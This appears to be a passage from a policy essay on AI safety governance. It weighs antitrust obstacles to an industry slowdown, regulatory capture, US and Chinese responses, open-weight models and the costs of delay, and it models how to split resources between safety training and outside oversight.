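Developers could agree among themselves faster than Congress could act, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could treat a pact to slow AI development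 as a restriction on output, in which case its safety purpose probably wouldn't make it legal.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count in an agreement's favor. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

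Existing safe harbours cover only some of what developers might want to do together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for genuine joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times as much. But it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research. The government also issued guidance in 2014 that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing information about AI dangers, but not necessarily for coordinating the speed of development. Roughly, then:

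| What developers might do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently to slow down | Lawful |
| Share information about attacks and vulnerabilities | Probably lawful if they keep out commercial plans |
| Do safety research together | Judged by the rule of reason, with some protection |
| Agree on capability limits or release dates | At serious risk of being illegal |
| Obey a speed limit set by Congress | Lawful, since no private agreement is needed |

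Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work on safety. He is right about the first three rows. Amodei asked for a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, which is narrower than a general exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

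The companies' request for an antitrust exemption hasn't found much support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption in November, though many wanted official guidance.

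Guidance wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. In late October, the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate its case from the others' (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

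Coordination is harder now because the plaintiffs rely on the public endorsements that followed Amodei's essay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a public promise to pace development can help rivals reach the better equilibrium, but real companies may now hesitate to make one. Legislation avoids this problem, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby for it together. The antitrust objection is therefore a reason to prefer public rules to private agreements, but not a reason to prefer training.

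### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, applies the term to Amodei's plan. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models can't. Since Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, most of those businesses would be exempt. The charge is more plausible for a company about to reach the frontier, because it would face the extra costs just as it became a serious competitor.

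Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic has accepted evaluators voluntarily and now wants the government to impose them on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were closed.

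Any remedy for a coordination failure has to bind rivals. A baker who wants to close on Sundays needs the other baker to close too, and would support a fine for opening on Sundays for that reason. We would therefore expect Anthropic to want to bind its competitors whether it is sincerely worried or seeking an advantage. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to want a common limit. A more useful test of a particular rule is whether it would burden its supporters as much as their rivals. A legal waiting period would delay Anthropic too, but it would be less of a burden if the company had already decided to wait.

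Karpf worries that the industry will capture the evaluators. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, while one with a similar salary would probably depend on people invested in the company's success.

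A public agency could pay evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers, which would make the evaluators less dependent on any one company. The agency might still lose staff to the industry. Karpf's objection is a reason for stronger public enforcement, while Sacks's is a reason for lighter rules, so a critic who cites both as evidence against governance has to explain which kind of capture is more dangerous.

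Governance can also give too much power to a few people. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Those officials could use their power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would make this harder. Without a regulator, though, unelected executives would keep much of the same power.

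### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called fears that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He has also argued that stricter rules could let China catch up.

The Trump administration has since accepted some forms of governance, such as the voluntary White House accord, the FTC's investigation and the hotline with China. But it still rejects sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". As of early December, Congress had not passed a law to slow frontier development.

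Beijing's first response was also hostile. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. *China Daily* called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

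Amodei's plan gives China some reason for suspicion because it combines international coordination with efforts to preserve the American lead. In November he endorsed three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The New Indian Express compares this to the Subversion world in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. It argues that the laggard in that model stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips.

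Export controls can slow the laggard directly, which gives the leader more time to be careful. But they also make the laggard less likely to trust an agreement, so the United States may have to choose between protecting its lead and persuading China to slow down too.

Both governments' responses leave room for some agreements. Amodei describes four levels of ambition for an agreement. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second is testing before release, possibly through a global standards body. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the fourth is a substantial slowdown or pause. A government that refuses a pause might still accept a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since it would give up little.

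The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall. It notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary international coordination highly unrealistic at present. Training has its clearest advantage here, because a developer can improve its models without permission from the US or Chinese government.

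### Developers that never join

A rule binds only the developers that regulators can identify and punish. Open-weight models are the hardest cases because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, and no regulator can recall every copy. Many small models would also fall outside Amodei's rules, which would spare their makers the compliance costs that worry Sacks, but people could use some of these models with few safeguards. A late entrant could also use better algorithms to build a dangerous model with fewer chips than the rules assume.

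The strongest argument for putting training first seems to be that a well-trained model refuses to help design a biological weapon even in a country with no AI law. But this protects people only against that model. Another developer can still build a dangerous one, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. For its original training to keep it safe, an open-weight model would have to resist retraining by anyone who had its weights, and nobody has shown that this is possible for a powerful model.

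Amodei offers a better reason to think that training could protect people from outsiders' models. He argues that safe AI systems are likely to be among our best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For instance, they could find and fix software flaws before a less careful developer's agents exploited them. This depends on safe systems staying ahead of dangerous ones and on defence being easier than attack. The need to stay ahead would also give careful developers a reason to keep racing.

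Governance can also extend its reach by giving outsiders reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members and helped poorer countries that joined. An AI agreement could offer members chips or access to advanced models and withhold them from outsiders. This would work better for limiting large training runs than for controlling a model file that people have already copied.

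### When a rule costs more than the race

Delay can lead to avoidable deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, an unnecessary year of delay could mean that many families lose someone in the same way. Han and colleagues' warning about blanket regulation also applies here, since a rule that forbids harmless risks can leave everyone worse off.

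Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of them. A rule that delayed the benefits by a year would forgo 1 unit, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Preventing a smaller disaster justifies much less delay. If the benefits were worth $1 trillion a year and the disaster would cost $300 billion, even a rule certain to prevent it would not justify a four-month delay.

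People who expect AI to cause extinction and people who expect it to cause expensive cyberattacks can reasonably disagree about a rule that delays AI research. Both should object if nobody uses the delay to make AI safer. The rule does less harm if it delays only the most dangerous research and lets doctors keep using existing models.

### If training and governance need each other

How best to divide a budget between training and governance depends partly on whether a safe outcome requires both to work, or whether either can prevent a disaster when the other fails. Many people could accept parts of both arguments and call the two complements, but this often means only that both are useful, which doesn't tell anyone how to divide the budget.

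Suppose that training has an 80% chance of working and governance a 40% chance, independently of each other. Someone has enough resources to raise either chance by 10 percentage points:

| | Chance of a safe outcome if both must work | Chance of a safe outcome if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | 88% |
| Training improves to 90% | 36% | 94% |
| Governance improves to 50% | 40% | 90% |

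If governance and training must both work, it is better to improve the weaker one. If either is enough, it is better to improve the stronger one, provided that equal gains in reliability take equal effort. In practice, the last few percentage points of reliability may take much more effort, which would favour improving the weaker one in both cases.

Better-behaved agents or better supervision might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so it is closer to a case where either training or governance is enough. A legal limit on dangerous capabilities is closer to a case where both must work, because regulators need a valid test to know when to apply the limit, and developers can ignore the test unless they have a legal duty to act on it. If training and governance are complements in this stricter sense, the next dollar should go to whichever is further behind. For frontier developers in December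 2026, there is a good case for spending it on the legal duty, since they already test their models but no federal regulator in the United States can require them to act on the results.

Money is often the easiest resource to divide between training and oversight, because it comes from different sources. A developer can pay for its own training research, but paying its evaluators creates the conflict of interest that worries Karpf. Anyone who holds this position should therefore want taxes or a levy to fund oversight, even if developers offer to pay for it.

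Skilled people are harder to divide between developers and outside evaluators. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, while METR has six researchers embedded there. If ten of those employees joined METR's team instead, Anthropic would lose less than a tenth of the staff it is moving, and the outside team would more than double. Those ten might learn less about making models safe than they would at Anthropic. But someone who thinks both kinds of work are necessary can't assume that the best researchers belong at a developer.

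The most demanding commitment concerns timing. A developer that believes both training and governance are necessary should hold back a dangerous model until someone outside the company can check it properly, even if its own researchers are satisfied with the training. It should also reject a deal in which the industry funds more alignment research and Congress gives up on binding rules. Legislators would have to start work before the tests were ready and write the law so that better tests could be adopted later.
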